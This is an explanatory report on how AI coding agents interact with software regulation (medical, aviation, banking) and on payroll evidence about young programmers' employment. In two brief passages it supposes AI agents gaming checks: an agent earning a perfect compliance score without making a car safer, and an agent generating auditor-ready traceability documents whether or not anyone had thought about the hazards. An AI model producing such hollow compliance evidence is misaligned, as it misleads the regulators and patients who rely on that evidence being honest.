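Postman, a well-known developer tool, has a serious free rival called Bruno. Bruno's yearly installs through Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, reached 54% of Postman's. But Bruno predates ChatGPT, and Postman's installs more than doubled between 2019 and 2026.

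Malo and colleagues suggest dates for checking whether the threat is real. By 2028, surveys comparable to Stack Overflow's should show whether more than 19% of in-house builders are replacing a vendor. By 2031, exposed vendors should be under visible pressure on prices, revenue or seats sold. If agents keep improving and neither change appears, customers were paying mostly for something other than the code.

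## What regulated software demands beyond working code

A payroll manager can start using a homemade program as soon as they trust it. US law penalises an employer for paying the wrong wage, but no federal agency has to approve the program that calculated it. No federal agency has to approve the dispatcher's scheduling tool either. Before anyone uses an infusion pump or an autopilot, its maker has to satisfy a regulator about how it built the software and how it knows the software is safe. Malo and colleagues cite Klotz's argument that systems like these will stay hard to replace even as development gets cheaper.

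These rules apply to ordinary software whether a person or an AI wrote it. Products that contain AI, such as a scanner that uses it to interpret images, must meet further rules.

### Medical devices

Most makers of medical software follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining it. They assign their software to safety classes based on the harm a failure could cause despite other safeguards. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, class A software can't injure anyone, class B software could injure someone but not seriously, and class C software could seriously injure or kill someone. For class A, the maker documents the requirements, the system tests and the release. Class B adds the architecture and the verification of the parts, and class C adds a detailed design. A maker that skips the classification has to treat everything as class C.

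When choosing the class, the maker must assume that the software will fail, so even a coding agent that never made a mistake would not lower the class of any product. Only a safeguard outside the software can do that, such as a mechanical stop, a second computer that checks the first, or a nurse who checks the result. The Johner Institute thinks many people misread the rule as applying beyond the choice of class.

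The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows why safeguards outside the software matter. Earlier models had hardware locks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. The Therac-25 relied on software instead, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Some of the faulty code came from an earlier model, where the locks had hidden its errors.

The Johner Institute advises makers to follow the class C requirements of IEC 62304 throughout, arguing that no professional team would skip detailed design or tests of individual parts. It calls the standard "the lower limit of non-professionalism". If that is right, much of what IEC 62304 adds to good engineering is documentation of the work.

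Meeting the standard isn't enough to get a product to market. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the current amendment, doesn't cover validation or final release of the device. In the US, makers of many devices must send a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before marketing them. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* defines basic and enhanced levels of documentation. According to the Johner Institute, a product needs the enhanced level if, for example, a fault could kill or seriously injure someone. The level affects only what the maker submits. RAPS's *FDA revamps device software premarket submissions* notes that makers also need procedures for software validation and risk analysis.

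In the EU, an independent company called a notified body has to assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices. The maker must also have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. Programming experience alone doesn't qualify someone for this role, which requires either a relevant degree and a year's experience in regulation or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience.

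EU hospitals may make devices for their own patients without a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs, which gives a nurse with a good idea one way to avoid some of this regulation. The hospital still has to meet the safety requirements, run a quality system and keep the documents.

### A dose calculation from hazard to update

Suppose a company wants its infusion pump to calculate a child's dose of a hypothetical medicine. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 600 mg, and the liquid contains 10 mg per millilitre. A child who weighs 20 kg should get 300 mg, or 30 ml. The calculation takes a few lines of code, which any current AI coding agent could write.

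The company starts with a hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone. For example, a nurse might read the child's weight from a scale set to pounds instead of kilograms and enter 44. The program multiplies 44 by 15, gets 660 mg, and cuts it to the 600 mg limit. The pump then delivers 60 ml, twice the right dose, even though the limit worked as designed. If an overdose could kill, the software belongs in class C.

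A pharmacist suggests comparing the weight with the child's age. The company adds a requirement that if the weight is outside the usual range for the age, the pump must not start until a second nurse has confirmed it. This check makes the pump safer but doesn't lower the class, because the same software carries it out. Having a pharmacist calculate each dose separately and compare it with the software's could lower the class, but the company would have to show that busy staff really make the comparison.

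Tracing links the hazard to the requirement, the requirement to the code that implements it, and the code to a test. An auditor can then start from the overdose and find the evidence that the software prevents it. A test that enters 20 kg and expects 30 ml can be labeled as covering the requirement without exercising the safeguard. A test of the safeguard enters 44, the weight in pounds, for a six-year-old and checks that the pump rejects the entry.

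Two years after release, the supplier doubles the strength of the liquid to 20 mg per millilitre. An agent can update the code in seconds, but pumps still running the old software would give the 20 kg child 600 mg instead of 300. Hospitals may also have both strengths on the shelf for months, so the software needs a way to identify which one is in the pump. The company has to work out what else the change affects, repeat the relevant tests and decide whether to go back to the regulator. In the US, it needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

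| Step | What a coding agent can do | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Collect known failures from accident reports | Which failures could happen on these wards, and how serious they would be |
| Requirements | Turn notes into numbered requirements and point out gaps | The dose, the limit and the usual weights |
| Design and code | Nearly all of it | Whether the safeguard still works if the calculation fails |
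| Tracing | Create and update the links | Whether each test really exercises the safeguard |
| Tests | Write and run them | The expected doses, from a source other than the code |
| Sign-off | Assemble the file | Whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Change after release | Find affected code, rerun tests, redraft documents | Whether to withdraw old versions or ask for a new approval |

An agent could suggest an answer to most of the questions in the last column, and its answers will probably get better. Hazard analysis depends most on local knowledge. Somebody has to know, for example, that one ward's scale reads in pounds. Sign-off legally requires a person or company that can be held responsible, however good the agent's suggestion is.

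### Aircraft software and independent checks

Aircraft software has a similar system, with more emphasis on who checks the work. The usual route to approval is DO-178C, a document that US and European regulators accept. It sorts software into five levels according to what a failure could do to the aircraft and the people in it. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that every requirement has a test. For some objectives, the person who checks the work can't be the one who did it.

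| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some people on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Discomfort or minor injuries, more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Going from level C to level A adds only nine objectives but 25 independent checks. An agent that writes code faster saves little of that effort.

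The tests also become more thorough. At level C, they have to run every line of code. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing to help the aircraft brake, make a good example. In a simplified version of the Airbus A320's logic in 1993, they rose if both main landing legs were carrying weight or the wheels were turning fast. Four tests are enough:

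| Left leg carries weight | Right leg carries weight | Wheels turn fast | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| No | Yes | Yes | Rise |

In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain (second row of the table). Its right landing gear touched down first, and its wheels slid on the water. The spoilers stayed down for about nine seconds, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had done what its specification required. An agent could write all four tests, but the software's behaviour in that accident would pass the second one. Catching the mistake in the specification took somebody who knew how aircraft land on wet runways in a crosswind.

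Regulators also have rules for the tools developers use. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator's guidance on DO-178C, sets out five levels of tool qualification, with level 1 the most demanding. A tool that writes level A software and could introduce an error needs level 1. A tool that only checks software, and could at worst miss an error, needs level 5, or level 4 if the team uses its results on level A or B software to justify skipping other work.

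A team can avoid qualifying a tool by checking everything it produces. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, applies the same idea to AI, saying that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Most companies will probably use coding agents this way, because qualification takes a long time and they would have to repeat some of it whenever the agent changed, which happens every few months. But then a company can use only as much of the agent's code as people can check.

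A second agent could do some of the checking. DO-178C allows a tool to replace the independent person, but a tool that replaces a check must itself be qualified. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same mistake. Developers of car software are working on related questions. ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Its slide deck *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

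### Banks and everyday products

Banks must control how they change their systems, though they don't need a regulator's approval for each program. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires them to test and record software changes. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who requested or made it. A bank's board has final responsibility for technology risks, including those from outside suppliers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting firms report incidents under DORA and several other laws through a single portal, which would cut some paperwork but leave the duty to test in place.

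In Britain, regulators can also hold individuals responsible. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new banking system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly.

The Cyber Resilience Act extends security rules to most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, the law as adopted in 2024 has required makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to assess security risks, keep technical documents and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Most can assess their own products' compliance. The law doesn't cover a tool that a trucking firm builds for itself and never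 sells.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly makes software a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses a court order to hand over evidence, the court can presume the product was defective. A company that can't explain the code its AI agent wrote would be in a weak position. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but an underpaid worker would have to use employment law instead.

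A domain expert who builds a tool for their own firm avoids most of these rules, but one who starts selling it takes on a software company's duties. For a small seller, providing five years of security updates may be a bigger barrier than writing the code.

### How companies use AI for regulated code

In *Generation and Verification* (2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues at Amazon and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO describe trying a coding assistant on real car software. The assistant could write code, edit it, and check it against rules based on the industry's standards. Developers could run the check themselves on any code, because the researchers didn't want the model that wrote a function to decide whether it needed checking.

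They compared AI-written functions with the company's own production code on 822 examples. The table shows the average number of rule violations per function:

| Code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Best model for each column | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Worst model for each column | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 0.24 |

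In C, even the worst model scored better on an automatic checker than engineers whose code runs in cars on the road, but Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that the models write better code. The models added a safety check to almost every function, such as making sure data had arrived before using it. Engineers often left the check out because they knew another part of the program had already done it. The checker looked at one function at a time, so it counted the omission as a violation. Unnecessary checks take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code will take to run, which matters in a brake controller.

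So an agent could earn a perfect compliance score without making the car any safer, and using a better agent wouldn't fix that. The study didn't test whether the generated functions worked, and its models are now old, so it is weak evidence of how well a current agent would write the code.

Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Checking got four mentions as the most-used function, and writing and editing got three each. The developers also checked code that people had written. One developer said the generated code always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. The developers were volunteers, and the study has no record of how much of the generated code went into a product.

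Other projects try to produce the evidence along with the code. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, combined code generation with automatic checks, tests and simulation to build an adaptive cruise control system. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, go further and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties. A language model drafts the program, and other software checks it against formal models that the developer never has to read. Wei and Zhu call the result a step toward certification. Somebody still has to think of the rule about weight and age before the method can prove that the pump follows it.

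Much of the software banks use is decades old, and few people still know the languages it is written in. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Morgan Stanley's in-house AI tool had gone through nine million lines of old code that year, and that the bank estimated this had saved 280,000 hours of work. The tool turns the code into a plain-English specification, and developers write the replacement from it.

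Replacing old code is in some ways easier than writing new code, because the new program's output can be checked against the existing system's. But if a bank's old program treats accounts opened before 1987 differently, a model can describe the exception without establishing whether it came from a law, a contract or a forgotten mistake. Somebody who knows the bank's history has to decide whether to keep it.

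### Whom the rules protect

Knowledge of the rules, legal responsibility, and a firm's existing approvals each protect different people, but those who say that regulation protects expertise often combine them.

Knowledge of the rules mostly protects compliance specialists, and it looks like the weakest of the three. Standards and guidance are written down, so an agent can read them and draft most of the documents they require. Stoppa (2025) writes in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* that aviation companies have so far left this work to experts. It is harder to look up what a particular auditor will accept, or which questions to raise before the design is fixed. Laycock (2026) argues in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* that questions such as whether a system will pass an audit don't come up during building unless an experienced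 engineer is involved. Laycock is chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells such engineers' time, but the dose example fits the argument, since nothing in the request for a calculator mentions pounds.

Legal responsibility should protect engineers' jobs for longer, because courts and regulators can't fine a coding agent. But it falls on the manufacturer, the bank's board or a named compliance officer, and rarely on programmers. Neither IEC 62304 nor DO-178C requires programmers to hold a licence. The number of jobs legal responsibility protects depends on how closely the people who bear it want the code read before they sign. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". If one engineer can responsibly approve the output of 20 agents, this responsibility protects that engineer's job but not the jobs of the programmers who used to write the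 code.

Existing approvals protect established firms, whether or not they keep their programmers. Under the FAA's guidance, a company with processes already accepted under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, may keep using them for new software under certain conditions, while a newcomer has to set up its processes under the current version, DO-178C. An older program that needs no changes can often go into a new aircraft based on its original approval.

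One of the conditions, though, is that the company hasn't significantly changed its processes or development environment. Handing most of the coding to agents might well count as such a change, in which case the company would have to move to DO-178C. That gives established firms a reason to keep working the old way for a while, which protects the people who work that way.

Established firms also have private records that are useful to an AI. Zinovyeva and colleagues could build their assistant because AUMOVIO had more than 6,000 documented functions, many linked to the requirements they had to meet. A start-up using the same model would have no comparable records.

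Regulation both helps and hinders domain experts. A pump maker needs a pharmacist for the hazard analysis, and the regulator will want to see that somebody competent did it. But a pharmacist who builds a better pump program alone with an AI agent can't sell it without a quality system, a compliance officer and enough money to wait for approval. In regulated fields, Brethorst's domain expert is more likely to become a valued employee than an independent builder.

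### Looser rules and automated compliance

This protection depends on rules that governments can change and on paperwork that AI may soon produce. The FAA describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software is safe. In 2019, EASA and the FAA set up a task force to develop criteria for judging alternatives, which it published in 2021. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules, including ending the five-year limit on certificates.

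Standards change slowly, however. The Johner Institute reports that a draft of the next edition of IEC 62304 would cut the three safety classes to two. But the committee received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft, and in July 2026 the institute thought publication might not come until 2029. Some German experts want to restore the distinction between classes B and C in another form. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, meanwhile, subject ordinary software to rules that did not previously cover it.

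Automated compliance may arrive sooner. The programming-tool maker AdaCore sells a product that combines AI-written code with formal proof and tracing, according to its own *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the AI applications on show at an EASA event in September 2026 included tools to help with certification.

Documents could also become less convincing if AI makes them easier to produce. In a draft of the new IEC 62304 from BSI, the British standards body, inspectors judge conformity from the documents, including an assessment of the maker's processes. The Johner Institute says that even some large corporations already write two versions of their software requirements, one for the auditors and one for the developers. An AI agent could produce the auditors' version overnight, with links from every hazard to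 a test, whether or not anyone had thought about the hazards. Regulators might respond by asking for evidence that is harder to fake, such as formal proofs, tests they run themselves or interviews with the people who made the decisions. Interviews would favour companies whose staff understand the product.

If honest compliance also becomes cheap, established firms have the most to lose. A pharmacist and one engineer could afford to submit pump software to a regulator, and the company with the 20-year-old approval would have to compete with them on how well the pump works.

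## What payroll and hiring data show about programmers

If agents can do much of a programmer's work, employers should be changing whom they hire and what they pay. The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP's records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

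### Young workers in exposed occupations

The study sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how easily a language model could automate each task. Software developers, accountants and customer service staff are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and warehouse labourers are in the least exposed.

Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data show no widespread loss of jobs. But Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower in June than a year earlier.

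Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not a count of jobs lost to AI. A boom in warehouse work would widen the gap even if nothing changed for young programmers. The age group as a whole shrank by only 1.9%.

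The comparison with older workers is more informative, because a slump in demand for accounting or software should have affected them too. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10%, similar to growth in other jobs.

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It had widened by nearly half a percentage point a month until then, and it widened slightly more slowly over the next 11 months, even though coding agents spread quickly in that period. Employers may take longer than 11 months to change their hiring plans, and programmers are only one of many exposed occupations.

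### Hiring, exits and pay

Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had aged out of that group by June 2026, so the group's size depends heavily on how many new people firms hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever someone appeared on a firm's payroll who hadn't been there the month before, and an exit whenever someone disappeared from it.

Both hiring and exits have fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, exits fell at least as much in the most AI-exposed fifth as in the least exposed, but hiring fell more in the most exposed fifth. So firms have mostly been hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. However, a study by Hyman and colleagues finds suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

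A general hiring freeze could produce some of this pattern without AI. A freeze hurts new graduates more than people who already have jobs, and occupations exposed to AI recruit many new graduates. But the same gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this explanation is weaker.

After inflation, base pay followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Average pay can hold steady even when starting pay falls, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with better-paid staff, so the researchers looked separately at new hires and people who stayed with their employer. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, whatever their age. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure.

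The records exclude bonuses and stock, which are largest in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI. A technology company could have considerably cut the total pay it offered new engineers without changing their base salaries.

### Software developers

The researchers publish a separate employment series for developers on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. As of October 21, 2026, it showed large declines since late 2022 for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for the rest. In slides from January, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 20% decline for the youngest group, using data up to September 2025. Later charts of the series show a decline of slightly over 20% for that group and growth of more than 20% for developers aged 41 to 49.

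The rise for older developers probably overstates what happened nationally. The sample includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP, and their total employment grew by 6.3%, twice as fast as US payrolls.

The starting date also matters because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023, so some of the decline in young developers may be a return to normal. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations from their analysis, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths barely changed, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. The technology slump therefore can't explain what happened to young accountants and customer service staff, but it could explain part of the decline in young programmers.

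Official surveys include too few young developers to measure their employment reliably. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, reaches only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, so its estimates for them often jump by 20% or more. Figures for developers of all ages are more reliable. Bessen's numbers on output and productivity imply that total US developer employment kept growing by about 3% a year between 2022 and 2025.

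Job advertisements are also recovering. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. Advertisements are weaker evidence than payroll records because many never lead to a hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI can lead employers to post more jobs they are less serious about filling.

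After ChatGPT's release, young developers' base pay unexpectedly grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the difference shrank towards the end of the data. Firms may have cut hiring mainly for their lowest-paid engineering jobs, which would raise average pay without anyone getting a raise. Fewer young people may also have been looking for these jobs, which would raise pay and reduce hiring.

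### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge, which beginners bring from their education, and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. To test this, they gave a language model ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and had it score each job from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. They then averaged the scores by occupation and labelled each occupation high or low in codified knowledge and high or low in tacit knowledge.

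Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Among mid-career and senior workers, it grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. When the researchers control for the share of workers with degrees, the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant, but the result for mid-career and senior workers still is.

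The codified result is therefore hard to distinguish from a bad market for graduates. The overlap is unsurprising, since people learn most codified knowledge in formal education. The tacit result is more robust, but the model was also told to count management, coaching and negotiation as tacit. The same pattern would appear if firms kept their managers and hired fewer beginners for reasons unrelated to AI.

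Neither result compares domain expertise with programming. The instructions classify programming as codified, along with law, accounting, medicine and checking whether work complies with written standards. Much of what a payroll specialist or a clinical coder knows would also count as codified. So the indices give some support to Brethorst's claim about judgment built up over a thousand payrolls, but they don't support the idea that knowing payroll law is safer than knowing Python.

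The exposure rankings also cast some doubt on that idea. Dispatchers, bookkeeping clerks, compliance officers and medical records technicians (a category that includes clinical coders) are all in the most exposed fifth of occupations, along with software developers. Brethorst's experts may be well placed to build software with an agent, but AI may also be able to do much of their original job.

### How strongly the data point to AI

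The main evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models as automation, where Claude does the task, or augmentation, where the person works on it with Claude's help. Pasting in an error message and asking for a fix is automation, while asking how the code works is augmentation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how much AI was used to automate work and how much it was used to augment it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was under four points at ages 26 to 30 and below one point after 40. Augmentation had no clear link with young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Interest rates and remote work do not obviously explain this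 pattern.

Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth also fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. This is weaker evidence, because states with many early users may also have had more technology companies that overhired during the pandemic.

The case against AI begins with education. The table compares growth in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth with growth in the least exposed, at firms that had used ADP since 2018:

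| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in growth, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees | −8.0 | 5.7 |

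Controlling for degrees halves the estimate, and the last figure isn't clearly different from zero. The right estimate depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, for example, the control removes a cause unrelated to AI, and the lower figure is better. If AI hurts graduates because it has learned what they studied, the control removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They can't narrow it much with these data because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are few similar jobs to compare.

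Employment in exposed occupations was also diverging from employment in less exposed ones before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. It returned to its starting level around November 2022. If the fall were only the reversal of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

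AI probably didn't cause some of that later decline either. According to the dashboard's notes, in a February 2026 update with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. The researchers think the earlier declines probably had other causes. The steep fall in young developers' employment just after 2022, when coding agents were not yet in wide use, is therefore poor evidence about AI.

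The American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, shows a far smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth (confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). The ADP gap over the same period was 13.2 points. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference, and without the weights the gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points.

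For programmers, though, the two sources agree better than the totals suggest. In professional services, information and finance, where many of them work, the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. The sources disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. The survey's estimate for the professional sector is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 7 to 35 points, and the sector also includes lawyers, bankers and consultants.

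Comparisons within the same firm have become less convincing since the first version. These comparisons remove the effect of any shock to a whole company, such as a collapse in its sales. In August 2025, they showed a decline of about 12% for the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed. With the same method and newer data, the estimate is about 5% and no longer statistically significant, although the next most exposed fifth still shows a decline of about 12%. The researchers' own summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that these results now depend more on technical choices.

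The paper's headline figure has also changed. The first version led with a 13% relative decline from a firm-level model, and the new one leads with the simple 19% shortfall. On a consistent measure, the gap widened by four points in a year, not the six that comparing the two headline figures would suggest.

### Remote work and outsourcing

Using data from professional networking profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that junior people's share of new hires fell in AI-exposed jobs, but that remote work could explain the decline instead. Beginners working from home can't easily watch a colleague work, so companies with remote teams may prefer to hire people who already know the job.

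Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records and got the opposite result. When they included both AI exposure and remote work, greater AI exposure was still associated with a falling junior share, but remote work was not. By 2025, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI had lost 1.5 more percentage points of junior hiring since 2019. One possible reason the results differ is that juniors are defined by age in ADP's records but by the seniority of their role in the networking data, so a 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer counts as junior only in the networking data.

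The replication doesn't settle the dispute. When the analysis leaves out remote work, greater AI exposure is already associated with a drop of about half a percentage point in the junior share between 2019 and 2022. That is nearly half the drop between 2019 and 2025, and most of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release.

Offshoring could also explain the decline, since companies may be able to hire abroad for jobs that people can do from home. If they were hiring young engineers abroad instead of in the US, American payrolls would show the same decline. The researchers therefore checked occupations that people generally can't do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in the jobs in this group that were more exposed to AI, so outsourcing and remote work probably aren't the whole explanation.

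That check is of little use for software developers, who can work from almost anywhere. The list of jobs that can't be done from home includes bookkeeping clerks, although many firms send bookkeeping abroad. To find out whether young American programmers are losing work to AI or to other countries, researchers would need to track what the same companies do with their overseas offices.

### Comparing firms that use AI

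ADP removes the names of its client firms, so researchers can't tell from the payroll data which firms use AI. Other studies have compared firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, based on US résumés and job advertisements. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to non-adopters, while senior employment hardly changed. Employers also stopped listing tasks that AI could do in their advertisements for junior jobs. Raymond and Dillon similarly found that Copilot adopters hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers.

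Evidence from Denmark suggests a cause other than AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same differences between age groups there, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the employer encouraged workers to use AI. If AI were replacing beginners, firms that encouraged its use should have cut junior hiring more than other firms.

The two results might be compatible if encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising work around AI. But American adopters may also have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. A company under pressure to cut costs might both buy AI tools and freeze graduate recruitment.

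A US Census Bureau paper by Tucker uses government records, so its sample doesn't depend on which firms choose ADP. Early-career hiring fell in industries more exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, but some of that trend may have started earlier. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other studies have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

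The slowdown in hiring may extend well beyond beginners. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

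That looks much worse than the 4% growth in ADP's most exposed fifth, but surviving firms tend to grow faster than the economy, and "white-collar" and "AI-exposed" don't cover the same jobs. The 1.5 million figure also depends on assuming that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. If growth was going to slow anyway, some of the missing jobs would never have existed.

### Whether domain knowledge earns more

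Brethorst's advice to learn an industry makes most sense if employers pay more for industry knowledge than they used to. Neither the ADP study nor the adoption studies measure whether they do. ADP records a person's occupation and base pay, so its data does not distinguish a developer with ten years in medical billing from one with ten years in video games.

The limited indirect evidence doesn't clearly favour domain expertise. In jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, experienced workers have done better in employment but not in pay. Tech Times UK reports that employers are looking for broader AI skills, which are neither traditional programming skills nor industry knowledge. The payments engineer's employer stopped advertising for engineers by area, which suggests that at least one company now values specialised knowledge less when recruiting.

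The growth in older developers' employment doesn't show which kind of knowledge employers want. A 45-year-old developer usually knows more than a 23-year-old about software, and also about the employer's business, customers and old systems.

A better test would compare advertised salaries for software jobs that differ only in whether they require experience in a field such as health care or freight, before and after agents became common. If Brethorst is right, the premium for that experience should have risen. Researchers would also need to check who gets the jobs. A hospital that pays more for an engineer who understands billing is paying for engineering skill and billing knowledge together. A nurse who learns to use agents would benefit from that premium only if the hospital considers nurses for the job.

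### Fewer beginners and fewer future experts

If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they will eventually have fewer experienced people to choose from, including the ones who check what agents produce.

A hypothetical example shows how slowly this would happen. Suppose an industry hires 100 beginners a year, and 60 of them become senior engineers after ten years and work for another 25. The industry therefore has 1,500 senior engineers. If it permanently cuts hiring by a fifth, that number doesn't change for ten years. After that, 48 people qualify each year instead of 60. Twenty years after the cut, the industry has 1,380 senior engineers, 8% fewer than before.

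No single firm has much reason to prevent this. Training a beginner costs money now, and a competitor can hire the trained engineer later. Junior staff used to cover much of that cost by doing useful routine work. In the model of how experts pass on tacit knowledge, AI breaks this exchange. Firms would also get less from the beginners they do hire if working with an AI assistant leaves people with a weaker grasp of the code, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

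There are weak early signs of a decline above age 25. In the ADP firms followed since 2021, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew 7.4 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least. In the smaller set of firms followed since 2018, the difference was 4.8 points and not statistically significant. *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a 1.7% fall over the year to April for exposed workers aged 31 to 34, but growth of 2% for those aged 35 to 40. The people whom firms didn't hire at 23 may now be missing from the older groups. AI may also have begun to replace somewhat more experienced workers, but these figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

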